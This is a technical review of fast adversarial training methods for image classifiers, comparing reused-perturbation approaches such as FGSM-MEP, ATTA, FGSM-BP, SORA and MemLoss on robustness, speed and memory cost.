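FGSM-MEP trained 3.6 times as fast as fresh PGD on CIFAR-10, while reuse gave ATTA-1 a speed-up of about 5. The penalty explains the difference. If the PGD baseline used ten attack steps, it needed 11 forward-backward passes per batch and FGSM-MEP needed about 3, a ratio of 3.7.

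### The start and the penalty measured separately

Jia and colleagues also trained with each ingredient alone, on the same CIFAR-10 setup:

| Start of the attack | Penalty | Clean accuracy | AA, best checkpoint | AA, last checkpoint | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 73.81% | 37.07% | 0.00% | 51 |
| FGSM-EP | No | 85.97% | 43.39% | 42.84% | 51 |
| FGSM-MEP | No | 86.33% | 43.99% | 43.26% | 51 |
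| Random | Yes | 84.41% | 46.80% | 46.80% | 73 |
| FGSM-MEP | Yes | 81.72% | 49.00% | 49.00% | 73 |

Starting from a saved perturbation prevents the collapse by itself, and training takes 51 minutes, the same as with a random start. The penalty alone also prevents the collapse, and it makes the model 2.8 points more robust than the saved start alone does. Using both adds another 2.2 points.

These differences are a better guide than the gains over the first row, because the random-start baseline is unusually weak. Its best checkpoint must come from before the collapse. If the model collapsed around epoch 74, as in the earlier run, that checkpoint also came before the learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105, which the other four models trained through. Any method that avoids collapse would then gain over the baseline's 37.07% partly by finishing the training schedule.

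FGSM-EP without the penalty is 5.3 points less robust than fresh PGD but has higher clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern for ATTA-1 on the same type of network, with a robustness gap of 3.5 points. The two groups used different training schedules, and both found that a reused one-step attack is weaker than a fresh multi-step one at this budget.

The penalty closes the gap, but the comparison with fresh PGD is uneven because Jia and colleagues did not add the penalty to PGD training. Penalties on changes in the predictions also help multi-step training, and TRADES is the standard example. The penalty lowered FGSM-MEP's clean accuracy by 4.6 points, and TRADES makes a similar trade of clean accuracy for robustness. The results show that one-step training with a saved start and a penalty can match multi-step training without the penalty.

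### Does the theory explain the result?

Jia and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a saved start should beat a random one. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the new perturbation lies within a Euclidean distance ε of the start and that the step size α is at most ε. It concludes that the expected length of the new perturbation satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta_{adv}\|_2\big] \le \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}}$$

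where d is the number of pixel values in an image. They compare this with a bound of ε√(d/3) for a random start, taken from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, and infer that attacks from a saved start converge faster.

The assumption almost never holds, because the step's Euclidean length usually exceeds ε. The attack moves each of the d pixel values by α, so the step has length α√d before clipping. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. With ε at 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, the unclipped step would stay within ε only if α were at most 0.14 levels. Clipping shortens the step, because pixel values already at the edge of their allowed range can't move further out. But if α equals ε, a single value that moves by the full step already gives a length of ε, so any change to another value exceeds it.

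The conclusion can also fail when the assumption holds. Suppose every pixel of the saved perturbation is at +ε and every gradient is still positive. Clipping cancels the step, so the new perturbation equals the saved one and the distance between them is zero. But the new perturbation has length ε√d, or 443 levels, while the proposition's upper bound is 0.14. The distance between the two perturbations does not determine how long the saved one is. Jia and colleagues put the proof in a supplement, but this example contradicts the statement as printed, so no proof of it can be correct.

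The bound for a random start is also the wrong comparison, because it measures the length of the noise before the attack takes its step. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a mean square of ε²/3 per pixel, which gives a length of ε√(d/3), or 256 levels. After the usual step of 1.25ε and clipping, the perturbation has a root-mean-square length of about 0.89ε√d, or 394 levels.

A short perturbation doesn't show that an attack has converged, since even the clean image has a perturbation of length zero. Under the FOSC measure of Wang and colleagues, a perturbation with every pixel at the correct edge of the budget has fully converged, even though it is the longest the budget allows. The measured results don't depend on Proposition 1, but why a saved start helps remains an empirical question. Teymourian and colleagues' account, in which varying the size of the attack keeps the model from overfitting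 to one distance, fits the results better.

### Weighting past attacks and averaging models

The same group extended the method to FGSM-PGK in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*. FGSM-MEP discounts old gradients only by age, while FGSM-PGK also weights each one by how well that epoch's attack worked, so an attack that failed to fool the model has less influence on the next starting perturbation.

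FGSM-PGK also averages the model's weights, changing the decay rate of the average during training. The group found that ordinary weight averaging gave only a small gain in robustness with one-step training, because some of the averaged models weren't robust. The gain can be much larger in multi-step training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, weight averaging added about 6 points to the AutoAttack accuracy of fresh PGD on CIFAR-10.

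### Larger budgets

Most of the evidence that history-based starts prevent collapse comes from ε = 8/255. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* that earlier one-step methods fell to near-zero robustness at large budgets, and that the collapse came with sudden jumps in the training loss. Their method, ConvergeSmooth, limits how much the loss changes from one epoch to the next and works with any training attack. They also combined it with FGSM-MEP, which suggests that a history-based start and the penalty were not enough at those budgets.

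Zareapoor and Shamsolmoali (2025) also report in *Rethinking Fast Adversarial Training* that collapse is most common at large budgets and is accompanied by irregular jumps in the loss. They stabilise training with Douglas–Rachford splitting, which divides an optimisation problem into parts and alternates between them.

One-step training with reused perturbations doesn't always collapse at large budgets. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ATTA-1 kept most of fresh PGD-10's robustness at ε = 16/255. But that run lasted only 30 epochs, and random-start FGSM had not collapsed by epoch 30 in Jia and colleagues' run either, though at half the budget. If Huang and colleagues kept their step of 4/255 at ε = 16/255, the small step may also have protected the model. A saved start is most likely to fail in longer runs with large steps and large budgets.

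At the usual budget, ConvergeSmooth can reduce robustness. In *FastAT Benchmark*, combining it with FGSM-MEP gave 45.35% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 4.5 points less than the benchmark's version of Jia and colleagues' method without ConvergeSmooth. However, adding it to random-start FGSM raised the average from 43.09% to 48.64%.

### One-step methods in 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* lists Jia and colleagues' method as FGSM-PGI. The benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs with the same network, weight averaging and label smoothing, and repeats each run with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training to prevent collapse.

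| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |

FGSM-PGI came within 0.6 points of fresh PGD on all three datasets and trained about 2.6 times as fast, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.6 points lower. These results are the best independent support for Jia and colleagues' claim, because the benchmark gave both methods the same training setup. However, they do not reproduce the small lead over fresh PGD that the original paper reported.

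The benchmark is a weaker test of whether a method collapses. It keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a model that collapses late can still score well. Even plain FGSM scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10. But an early collapse seems unlikely for FGSM-PGI, because its results barely varied between seeds and an early collapse in any run would probably have lowered its average well below that of fresh PGD.

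In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues published SORA, which prevents collapse without saved perturbations. It reuses a single number from earlier batches to set the size of the attack step. Let r be the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the end of a step, divided by the slope at the start. If the loss is quadratic along that direction, the slope falls evenly. A slope that falls from 1 to r over a step of size α reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at a distance of α/(1 − r). SORA replaces the α in that formula with a constant and caps the result:

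$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\epsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-r}\Big)$$

SORA uses the cap once r is above about 0.68, which includes cases where r is 1 or more and the loss isn't levelling off. If the slope halves over a step, α* is 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA estimates r from a running average over earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes, and then draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*. It does not clip the total perturbation to ε, so with its random start a pixel can move by as much as 3ε during training.

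On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step for nearly all of training, so the adaptive rule had little effect. The rule mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures, where SORA kept adjusting its step. SORA reached 35.54% accuracy there under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. AAER, which penalises attacks that lower the loss instead of raising it, fell to 1.89%, no better than N-FGSM, the variant with stronger random noise. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step from SORA, its accuracy on PathMNIST under PGD-10 dropped from 45.56% to 17.23%. SORA's lead over AAER was smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at 18.56% to 17.18%.

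Both N-FGSM and AAER had looked stable on CIFAR-10, so good results there don't guarantee that a method is safe on harder images. The prior-guided methods have not faced the same test, since Teymourian and colleagues did not include FGSM-EP, FGSM-MEP or FGSM-PGK among their baselines. They chose Huang and colleagues' ATAS to represent the ATTA line because they consider it a stronger extension. ATAS gives each image its own step size, smaller for images whose gradients have been large. *FastAT Benchmark* includes FGSM-PGI but not SORA, ATTA or ATAS, so the two comparisons can't show whether saved starts or adaptive steps protect better.

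## Must a saved perturbation belong to the same image, and what does storage cost?

FGSM-EP and ATTA save one perturbation for every training image. This takes little storage on CIFAR-10, but at full precision the perturbations for ImageNet would fill about 770 GB. Jia and colleagues therefore also tested FGSM-BP, which saves only the perturbations from the previous batch (BP) and adds them to the next batch of images. On CIFAR-10 it was almost as robust as FGSM-EP, which raises the question of how much it matters that a saved perturbation came from the same image.

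With b counting batches, the attack is

$$\delta_{b+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_b + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_b, y)\big)\Big)$$

where x is an image in batch b + 1 and δ_b is the perturbation of the image that held the same position in batch b. The order is random, so the two images usually have nothing in common. The pseudocode that Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for "Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training"*, provide starts each epoch from random noise and overwrites the saved batch after every attack.

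FGSM-BP starts each attack from a perturbation that is only one weight update old, compared with 391 updates on average in FGSM-EP, but that perturbation was computed for a different image. Free training similarly passes the last perturbation of one batch to the next, and Zheng and colleagues discuss the resulting mismatch in an appendix.

### Robustness without a match

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a ResNet-18. The penalty is a loss term that Jia and colleagues add to discourage changes in the model's predictions.

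| Start of the attack | No penalty, best checkpoint | No penalty, last | Penalty, best checkpoint | Penalty, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07% | 0.00% | 46.80% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 43.30% | 42.08% | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 43.39% | 42.84% | 47.94% | 46.83% |

At the best checkpoint, FGSM-EP leads FGSM-BP by 0.09 points without the penalty and by 0.47 with it. At the last checkpoint with the penalty, FGSM-BP leads by 0.34. Jia and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no measure of spread. In *FastAT Benchmark*, their method varied by about 0.1 points between random seeds, so the 0.09-point gap could easily be noise.

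FGSM-EP has a slightly clearer lead on harder data, with 24.39% against 23.63% for FGSM-BP on CIFAR-100, and 14.93% against 14.15% on Tiny-ImageNet at the last checkpoint. Across the three datasets, keeping the image's own perturbation gained less than one percentage point.

FGSM-BP also avoided catastrophic overfitting without the penalty, so the protection doesn't depend on information about the particular image. It is less clear why another image's perturbation protects a model when random noise does not. Wong and colleagues suspected that one-step training fails when attacks always start at the clean image and end at the edge of the budget, because the model overfits to that narrow set of perturbations. Random and saved starts both avoid this pattern. One difference between them is the step size, which is 1.25ε for the random start and, according to the later paper *Revisiting and Exploring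 Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, ε for the previous-epoch start.

Jia and colleagues' proof assumes that every pixel of the saved perturbation is uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, like random noise. It therefore gives the same result for FGSM-EP, FGSM-BP and a random start, so it can't show whether the perturbation must belong to the same image.

### Does FGSM-EP keep the match?

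The comparison fairly tests whether a perturbation must match its image only if FGSM-EP adds each perturbation to the same part of the image it was computed on. The pseudocode saves a perturbation under the image's number and adds it to the same image in the next epoch, with no step to undo the random crop and mirroring. If the experiments followed the pseudocode and used the standard augmentation, most perturbations were misaligned with their images. In that case, Jia and colleagues compared misaligned perturbations from the right image with perturbations from the wrong image, and never tested correctly aligned ones.

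Zheng and colleagues ran that test, and ATTA lost 6 to 8 points without inverse augmentation. The two sets of results are consistent if exact alignment matters and a misaligned perturbation from the same image helps little more than one from a different image.

Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, examined what happens to a saved perturbation when augmentation keeps changing the image. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and accumulated perturbations across epochs with FGSM-MEP, the momentum method of Jia and colleagues. They did the same for test images, without using those images to update the weights. They then tested each perturbation on the original image and on augmented copies. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations often fooled the model on the originals but did so much less often on the copies. The accumulated perturbations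 worked about equally well on both, and they beat the FGSM and PGD perturbations on the copies.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the method produces, for each image and its augmented copies, a universal adversarial perturbation, meaning one that fools the model on many inputs. This makes sense because steps computed on different crops add up only where they agree, and the parts they share must still work after a shift of a few pixels. A perturbation that general may also work on other images, which would help explain why FGSM-BP does so well. The test covered only copies of the same image, so the effect on other images is an inference.

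### Why a mismatch might cost ATTA more

ATTA without the inverse step also accumulated perturbations over many different crops, but it was still much less robust. This may be due to step size, since ATTA moves each pixel by about half of ε, while FGSM-EP probably moves it by the full ε.

With a step of ε, a pixel at the wrong edge of the budget returns to its clean value, so no pixel can end up on the wrong side, wherever it started. A step of ε/2 moves the same pixel only halfway back. Two steps of ε in the same direction put a pixel at the edge of the budget regardless of its starting value.

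A simple model gives a rough size for the effect. Assume that the loss is linear, that all gradients are equally large, and that each new gradient sign is unrelated to the saved perturbation. After many steps, a pixel is then equally likely to be at any of the positions that the step size allows. For α = ε, these are −ε, 0 and +ε. If the gradient is now positive, the next step moves them to 0, +ε and +ε, which average 0.67ε. For α = ε/2, there are five positions, and the average after the next step is 0.4ε.

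| Step size | Average useful change, unrelated start | Average useful change, fully matched start | Loss from the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.67ε | ε | 0.33ε |
| ε/2 | 0.40ε | ε | 0.60ε |

In this model, halving the step size nearly doubles the harm from a bad start. The model is crude, because a real perturbation shifted by three pixels is still somewhat related to the image under it, and real loss functions are curved. It also implies that a full step from the clean image is the perfect attack, yet training with that attack leads to collapse. The two experiments also used different networks, training schedules and test attacks, any of which could explain part of the difference. Testing FGSM-EP with and without inverse augmentation at both step sizes would separate these explanations, but neither group reports such a test.

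### How much memory the perturbations need

A perturbation has one value for each colour channel of each pixel, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the 50,000 training images need about 154 million values. At the usual 32 bits (4 bytes) per value, they take up 614 MB. The table extends the calculation to larger datasets.

| Dataset and stored size | Values per image | Total at 32 bits | Total at 8 bits |
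|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 614 MB | 154 MB |
| CIFAR-10 with ATTA's border, 40 × 40 | 4,800 | 960 MB | 240 MB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 4.9 GB | 1.2 GB |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 771 GB | 193 GB |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 1,008 GB | 252 GB |

ATTA adds a border so that it can reverse the random crops, which increases total storage by 56% on CIFAR-10. Reversing the augmentation is harder on ImageNet because the usual random crops also rescale the image. A program would have to resample each perturbation before saving it, which blurs a pattern that depends on the sign of each pixel.

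FGSM-MEP also stores a running sum of gradients, which doubles the totals to 1.2 GB for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 TB for ImageNet at 32 bits. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a tradeoff, since the momentum adds a lot of memory but no running time. FGSM-BP needs only 154 MB with batches of 256 ImageNet images.

The CIFAR-10 perturbations fit on a graphics card next to the model, so reading and writing them takes almost no time. The ImageNet perturbations have to be kept in the computer's main memory or on disk. With a disk that reads and writes 0.5 GB per second, reading and rewriting all of them once per epoch would take about 51 minutes at 32 bits, or 13 minutes at 8 bits. Jia and colleagues' 90-epoch FGSM-BP run on ImageNet took 63.7 hours on eight high-end cards, or about 42 minutes per epoch, so at 32 bits the disk traffic alone could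 take longer than the training. Main memory is fast enough to make the delay minor, if the machine has enough of it.

### Reuse on ImageNet

To limit memory use, Jia and colleagues used only FGSM-BP on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 with it and compared it with two other methods that need little compute. The table shows accuracy under PGD-50.

| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
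|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 48.28% | 33.08% | 12.92% | 127.7 |
| FGSM, random start | 48.67% | 32.66% | 0.00% | 44.5 |
| FGSM-BP | 49.10% | 34.93% | 14.33% | 63.7 |

FGSM-BP was the most robust at all three budgets, and it did not collapse at the largest, where random-start FGSM did. It took 43% longer than random-start FGSM, the same increase that the penalty caused on CIFAR-10, so these runs almost certainly include the penalty. Some or all of the gain may come from the penalty, since it can prevent the collapse without a saved start. Jia and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for ImageNet.

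*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) also starts from the previous batch's perturbations, and combines this with momentum and a step of ε. It gives the same reason for starting there, that the extra storage depends on the batch size and not on the size of the dataset.

Zheng and colleagues did run ATTA on ImageNet, with two attack steps per epoch (ATTA-2) and a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 11 GB of memory. They do not explain how they stored the perturbations, and their published code has training scripts only for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The card could hold at most 1.4% of the full-size perturbations at 32 bits (771 GB in total), or 6% at 8 bits. They must therefore have kept the perturbations off the card, made them much smaller, or not saved one for every image.

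Huang and colleagues shrank the perturbations when they trained ATTA-1 on ImageNet. Halving the height and width divides the storage by four. At 56 × 56 pixels, all of ImageNet would need 48 GB at 32 bits. However, neighbouring pixels then share one value, although the attack's gradient can change sign from one pixel to the next. Under PGD-10 at ε = 4/255, their ATTA-1 model still came within about a percentage point of FGSM-BP, which reached 36.24% accuracy with the penalty.

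Storing each value with fewer bits would keep the full resolution. With ε at 8 pixel levels, the 256 values of an 8-bit number, spread evenly between −ε and ε, are 0.06 levels apart. Rounding would therefore move a pixel's starting point by at most 0.03 levels, while the attack step moves it by 4 to 8. With a step of ε, two bits could be enough, because if the first perturbation uses only the values −ε, 0 and +ε, every later one does too, except at pixels so dark or bright that the valid pixel range limits the change. Two-bit perturbations for ImageNet would take 48 GB. Jia and colleagues don't report trying 8-bit or two-bit storage, but the rounding error is small enough that 8-bit storage would probably reduce robustness very little.

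### Sharing one perturbation among many images

If a saved perturbation contains little that is specific to its image, many images can share one. Pan and colleagues tested three ways to do this, all with Jia and colleagues' penalty:

- a single perturbation for the whole dataset;
- one perturbation per class, which the program picks by the image's label;
- a fixed set of perturbations, from which a small extra network picks one by looking at the features that the main model computes for the image.

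Each version updates the shared perturbation with the gradient signs of the images that use it. The feature-based version needs one extra forward pass per batch, while the other two need no more passes than FGSM-MEP. The table compares their AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs. FGSM-PGI is Jia and colleagues' method.

| Starting perturbation | Number stored (CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 / Tiny-ImageNet) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
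|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 50,000 / 50,000 / 100,000 | 48.97% | 26.50% | 17.56% |
| One for all images | 1 / 1 / 1 | 48.67% | 26.50% | 18.07% |
| One per class | 10 / 100 / 200 | 48.77% | 26.48% | 18.33% |
| Chosen by features | 50 / 200 / 300 | 49.18% | 26.63% | 18.56% |

On the CIFAR datasets, one shared perturbation performed within 0.3 points of 50,000 separate ones and took up 12 KB instead of 614 MB. The feature-based version gave similar results with 30, 50 and 100 perturbations on CIFAR-10.

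The apparent advantage of sharing on Tiny-ImageNet is doubtful. Pan and colleagues' figures for FGSM-PGI are identical to Jia and colleagues' 2022 figures for FGSM-MEP, so they were probably copied rather than rerun. Pan and colleagues also averaged the model's weights during training, which the 2022 runs did not do. Random-start FGSM scored 16.32% in their table against 14.08% in the older one, so the new training setup alone may raise scores by more than the 0.5 to 1 point lead of the shared perturbations.

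Pan and colleagues' tables also lack a control that starts from random noise and keeps the penalty, so it's hard to know how much the shared perturbation contributes. In Jia and colleagues' tests, that combination came close to FGSM-MEP on CIFAR-10, and weight averaging might have narrowed the gap further.

Matching the perturbation to the image can matter even less in the feature-based algorithm as printed. It computes the gradient at the image plus the shared perturbation, but then adds the resulting step to the clean image. The shared perturbation therefore affects only where the gradient is computed, and none of it remains in the final attack. In ATTA, by contrast, a mismatched perturbation does more damage because the small step leaves much of it in place.

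Pan and colleagues did not test ImageNet, where sharing perturbations would save the most storage. A single shared perturbation would take 0.6 MB, and one for each of the 1,000 classes would take 602 MB, small enough for any current graphics card.

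## What is gained by training on old adversarial examples unchanged?

A training program can refine a saved adversarial example and store the result in its place, as ATTA, FGSM-MEP and Liu and colleagues' SIM-Adv do, or replay the example by adding it unchanged to the training loss. Refining reduces the number of attack steps. Replay gives the model a second training signal but doesn't reduce attack steps, because the model still trains on a new attack in every epoch. The argument for replay is that a model that adapts to the newest attack may become vulnerable again to the previous one.

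### How MemLoss works

Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, added replay to TRADES, the objective that penalises any change in the model's predictions when an attack alters the image. In epoch n, the program runs a fresh ten-step attack on each image x to get x′ₙ, and it also loads the example x′ₙ₋₁ that it saved in the previous epoch. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'_n)\big) + \beta'\big(1-p_y(x'_{n-1})\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'_{n-1})\big)$$

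The first two terms are the TRADES loss, where CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The third pulls the predictions on the old example towards those on the clean image. Its weight depends on p_y, the probability that the current model gives the correct class on the old example. Mahdi and colleagues set β to 5 and β′ to 2, so the old example gets a weight of 0.2 when p_y is 0.9 and 1.6 when p_y is 0.2. The fresh example always has a weight of 5, so the old example's weight is at most 40% of the fresh one's.

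The general formula sums this term over the last K epochs, but Mahdi and colleagues use only K = 1 because, they say, a larger K needs more memory and computation, and K = 1 gave the best results. They cite the supplement for that comparison, but it isn't there. The printed pseudocode also wouldn't test larger values correctly, because it shifts the saved examples in an order that overwrites some before copying them. As a result, the memory never holds examples from more than two epochs, whatever K is.

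### Do models forget earlier attacks?

Mahdi and colleagues motivate the method with a toy problem. They trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in a plane, using PGD attacks with ε = 0.1 for 120 epochs, and plotted its decision boundary, the line between the regions it assigns to the two classes. After epoch 116, the boundary fit that epoch's attacks but misclassified more of the attacks from epoch 115 than the previous boundary had. They give no error rates, plot only one pair of epochs from one run, and don't show whether the extra loss term fixes the problem in this setting.

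Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, divided training into five stages, collected the adversarial examples that the model classified correctly in each stage, and tested the final model on them. At ε = 8/255, the final model misclassified 10.0% of these examples on CIFAR-10, 13.5% on CIFAR-100 and 24.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The age of the examples made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the final model misclassified 11.6% of those from the first stage and 9.8% of those from the last. If the model were steadily forgetting old examples as it learned new ones, it should have misclassified far fewer of the newest. The errors look more like constant turnover among borderline examples. The test also included only examples that the model had initially classified correctly, so it missed any that the model first got wrong and later got right. The Tiny-ImageNet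 results fit forgetting better, because the final model misclassified 41% of the first-stage examples there.

In a second experiment, which showed a larger effect, Wang and Ding trained one new model on each stage's saved examples in turn, without showing it the earlier sets again. Its accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 set fell from 93.30% to 42.24%. This probably exaggerates the forgetting, because the model converged on each fixed set before moving to the next, whereas in ordinary adversarial training the examples change a little every epoch.

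Forgetting is consistent with the high transferability that Zheng and colleagues measured between neighbouring checkpoints, since both findings imply that last epoch's examples still fool the model. Zheng and colleagues concluded that an attack can continue from where it stopped, and Mahdi and colleagues concluded that the model needs to see the old example again.

High transferability also limits how much replay can add. If an old example fools the model in the same way as the fresh one, replaying it is nearly the same as increasing the fresh one's weight. If the model now classifies the old example confidently and correctly, the factor 1 − p_y almost removes it from the loss. Replay adds something new only when the old example exposes an error the fresh attack missed.

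*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) reports forgetting based on the strength of attacks rather than their age, with a model losing accuracy on weaker attacks as it moves on to stronger ones. Its remedy is to fill each batch with equal numbers of examples from PGD with 0, 1, 2 and more steps, up to the current strength. These examples are all freshly generated, so old ones don't need to be stored.

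### Robustness and clean accuracy

Mahdi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They added the replay term to TRADES and to HAT, which tries to recover clean accuracy by moving the decision boundary no further from the clean images than necessary. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

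| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.85% / 48.84% | 54.26% / 21.98% | 90.49% / 49.65% |
| TRADES with MemLoss | 83.08% / 49.79% | 56.81% / 24.24% | 90.10% / 51.58% |
| HAT | 84.35% / 47.41% | 55.99% / 21.74% | 91.79% / 51.13% |
| HAT with MemLoss | 85.51% / 49.24% | 59.84% / 22.76% | 91.40% / 51.71% |

Replay improved robust accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, and improved clean accuracy in four. The two SVHN models lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy.

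Mahdi and colleagues report a single run for each setting. They also chose each model's best checkpoint by its PGD-20 accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the accuracies in every row. In *FastAT Benchmark*, the AutoAttack accuracy of the stable methods usually varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between random seeds, so the 0.95-point gain on CIFAR-10 is probably more than noise.

The CIFAR-100 gain is the largest but the most doubtful, because the baseline looks weak. Wang and Ding trained plain TRADES on a very similar network and got 25.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4 points more than Mahdi and colleagues' TRADES model and 1.7 points more than their MemLoss model. On CIFAR-10, the two groups' TRADES results agree to within 0.3 points.

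The extra term also strengthens the total penalty, which usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. To account for this, Mahdi and colleagues varied β for both methods on CIFAR-10 and plotted robust accuracy against clean accuracy. MemLoss was more robust than TRADES at similar clean accuracy. In their ablation, MemLoss with β lowered to 3 had the same 48.87% accuracy under AutoAttack as TRADES with β = 5, but its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. So on CIFAR-10 the replay term seems to improve the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy.

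It is less clear that the improvement comes from the age of the examples. In the ablation, a version without the factor 1 − p_y scored 48.60%, and a version that compares the old example with the new one instead of the clean image scored 48.58%. Both are within 0.3 points of the main version, and the three versions used different values of β and β′. No version replaces the old example with a second copy of the fresh one, weighted in the same way. That control would show whether using old examples matters or whether extra weight on difficult examples is enough.

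At a larger budget of 12/255, MemLoss scored only 0.3 points higher than TRADES on robustness but 3.0 points higher on clean accuracy. Mahdi and colleagues set β to 2.5 for MemLoss and 6 for TRADES in that test, so the lower β may account for much of the gain in clean accuracy.

### Computation and augmentation

Replay makes training slightly slower. TRADES with a ten-step attack needs ten pairs of forward and backward passes for the attack and two for the weight update, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image. MemLoss needs one more pair for the old example, for a total of 13 instead of 12, or about 8% more computation. Mahdi and colleagues describe the old examples as free, which is true of generating them but not of training on them. The extra pair would matter more in one-step training, where it would raise the total from three to four. MemLoss needs the same storage as a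 method that saves one perturbation per image.

Mahdi and colleagues do not mention data augmentation, but they describe their setup as "very much the same" as the HAT paper's, and their clean accuracies are typical of training with random crops and mirroring. If they did use these, the pseudocode is missing a step, because it saves each example under its image's index and never matches the old crop to the new one. The replay term would then compare predictions on two different crops of the same image, one clean and one attacked.

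Such a mismatch would do less harm in MemLoss than in ATTA, where it puts the perturbation on the wrong pixels. MemLoss keeps the old perturbation on the crop it was made for, so the old example is still adversarially valid. But with mismatched crops, the term would also teach the model to give the same answer when an image shifts by a few pixels, which might explain part of the gain in clean accuracy. A run with matched crops would settle this.

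### Keeping old examples or old models

Wang and Ding tested a different form of replay, borrowed from continual learning, the study of models that learn a series of tasks without losing performance on earlier ones. They kept a buffer of 500,000 adversarial examples, equal to ten epochs of CIFAR-10, and trained on random draws from it alongside new PGD-10 examples. They tried four ways of managing the buffer, with both the Mądry and the TRADES objectives. AutoAttack accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +1.0 points, and clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points in every case.

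Their own method, AMS, instead saves a checkpoint of the model every 20 epochs and trains the current model to agree with the saved ones on the current adversarial examples, giving more weight to a saved model when it is confident in the correct class. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, AMS raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.70% to 51.63% with the Mądry objective, and from 49.11% to 51.22% with TRADES. It also halved the measured forgetting. Old models may have helped more than old examples because a model can be useful on any new input, while an example tests only a single point. Wang and Ding don't report error bars either.

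Replay may work better when it is more selective. *AT-AER* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filters the adversarial examples from earlier training before reusing them, and reports a gap of less than one percentage point between the best and last checkpoints. It also changes the learning rate, weight decay and attack strength during training and averages the model's weights. Any of these could reduce robust overfitting, so the result is weak evidence for the effect of reuse alone.

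### Blending old and new examples in one step

FGSM-PCO, the method in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, combines refining with replay. It takes one gradient step from last epoch's example x*ₜ₋₁, and then trains on a blend of the old example and an enlarged version of the new one:

$$x_{train} = \lambda\, x^*_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\big(x^*_{t-1} + 2\epsilon\, g_t\big)$$

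Here g_t is the sign of the gradient at the old example, and λ is the probability that the model gives the correct class after an ordinary step of size ε. The old example appears in both parts, so the formula simplifies to

$$x_{train} = x^*_{t-1} + 2(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon\, g_t$$

The blend is therefore a one-step attack with an adjustable step size. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 50% after the new attack, the step is ε. If the attack fails and the probability is 95%, the step shrinks to 0.1ε, and the model trains on the old example almost unchanged.

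The shrinking step could explain why FGSM-PCO resists catastrophic overfitting. A collapsed model fails at distances smaller than the full FGSM step, and shrinking the step moves the training examples back towards those distances. Switching to FGSM-PCO can also restore robust accuracy after a collapse. It did so when plain FGSM training collapsed at epoch 16 on CIFAR-10 and when FGSM-MEP collapsed at epoch 50 on Tiny-ImageNet.

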